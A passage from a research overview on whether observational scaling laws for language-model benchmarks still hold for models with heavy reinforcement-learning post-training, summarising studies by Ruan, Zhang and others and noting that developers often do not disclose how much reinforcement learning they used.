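Many recent models go through extensive reinforcement learning, in which they attempt problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. This could weaken an observational law in two ways. It may raise scores in mathematics and code without the accompanying rise on other benchmarks that the formula predicts. It also uses compute that the usual estimate from parameters and pretraining tokens leaves out.

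Ruan and colleagues' tests ended in September 2024 and focused on base models and ordinary prompting, with only a few instruction-tuned models. Zhang and colleagues included newer families such as Qwen3, GPT-OSS and Nemotron-Cascade, which Nvidia trained with several stages of reinforcement learning. But they plotted all models against pretraining compute and didn't report a separate test for those with heavy reinforcement learning. No one appears to have published a direct test of Ruan and colleagues' equations on heavily reinforcement-trained models.

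*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that pretraining loss strongly predicted the pass rate after a given amount of reinforcement learning, but predicted the pass rate before reinforcement learning less well. The test problems were of intermediate difficulty, and no model came close to a perfect score.

*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) measured how efficiently models learned mathematics from reinforcement learning. A formula fitted to models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters accurately predicted the learning efficiency of a 72-billion-parameter model, although the gains from size began to shrink above 32 billion. Both studies controlled or measured the amount of reinforcement learning. Forecasters comparing public models often can't do either, because developers may not disclose how much they used.
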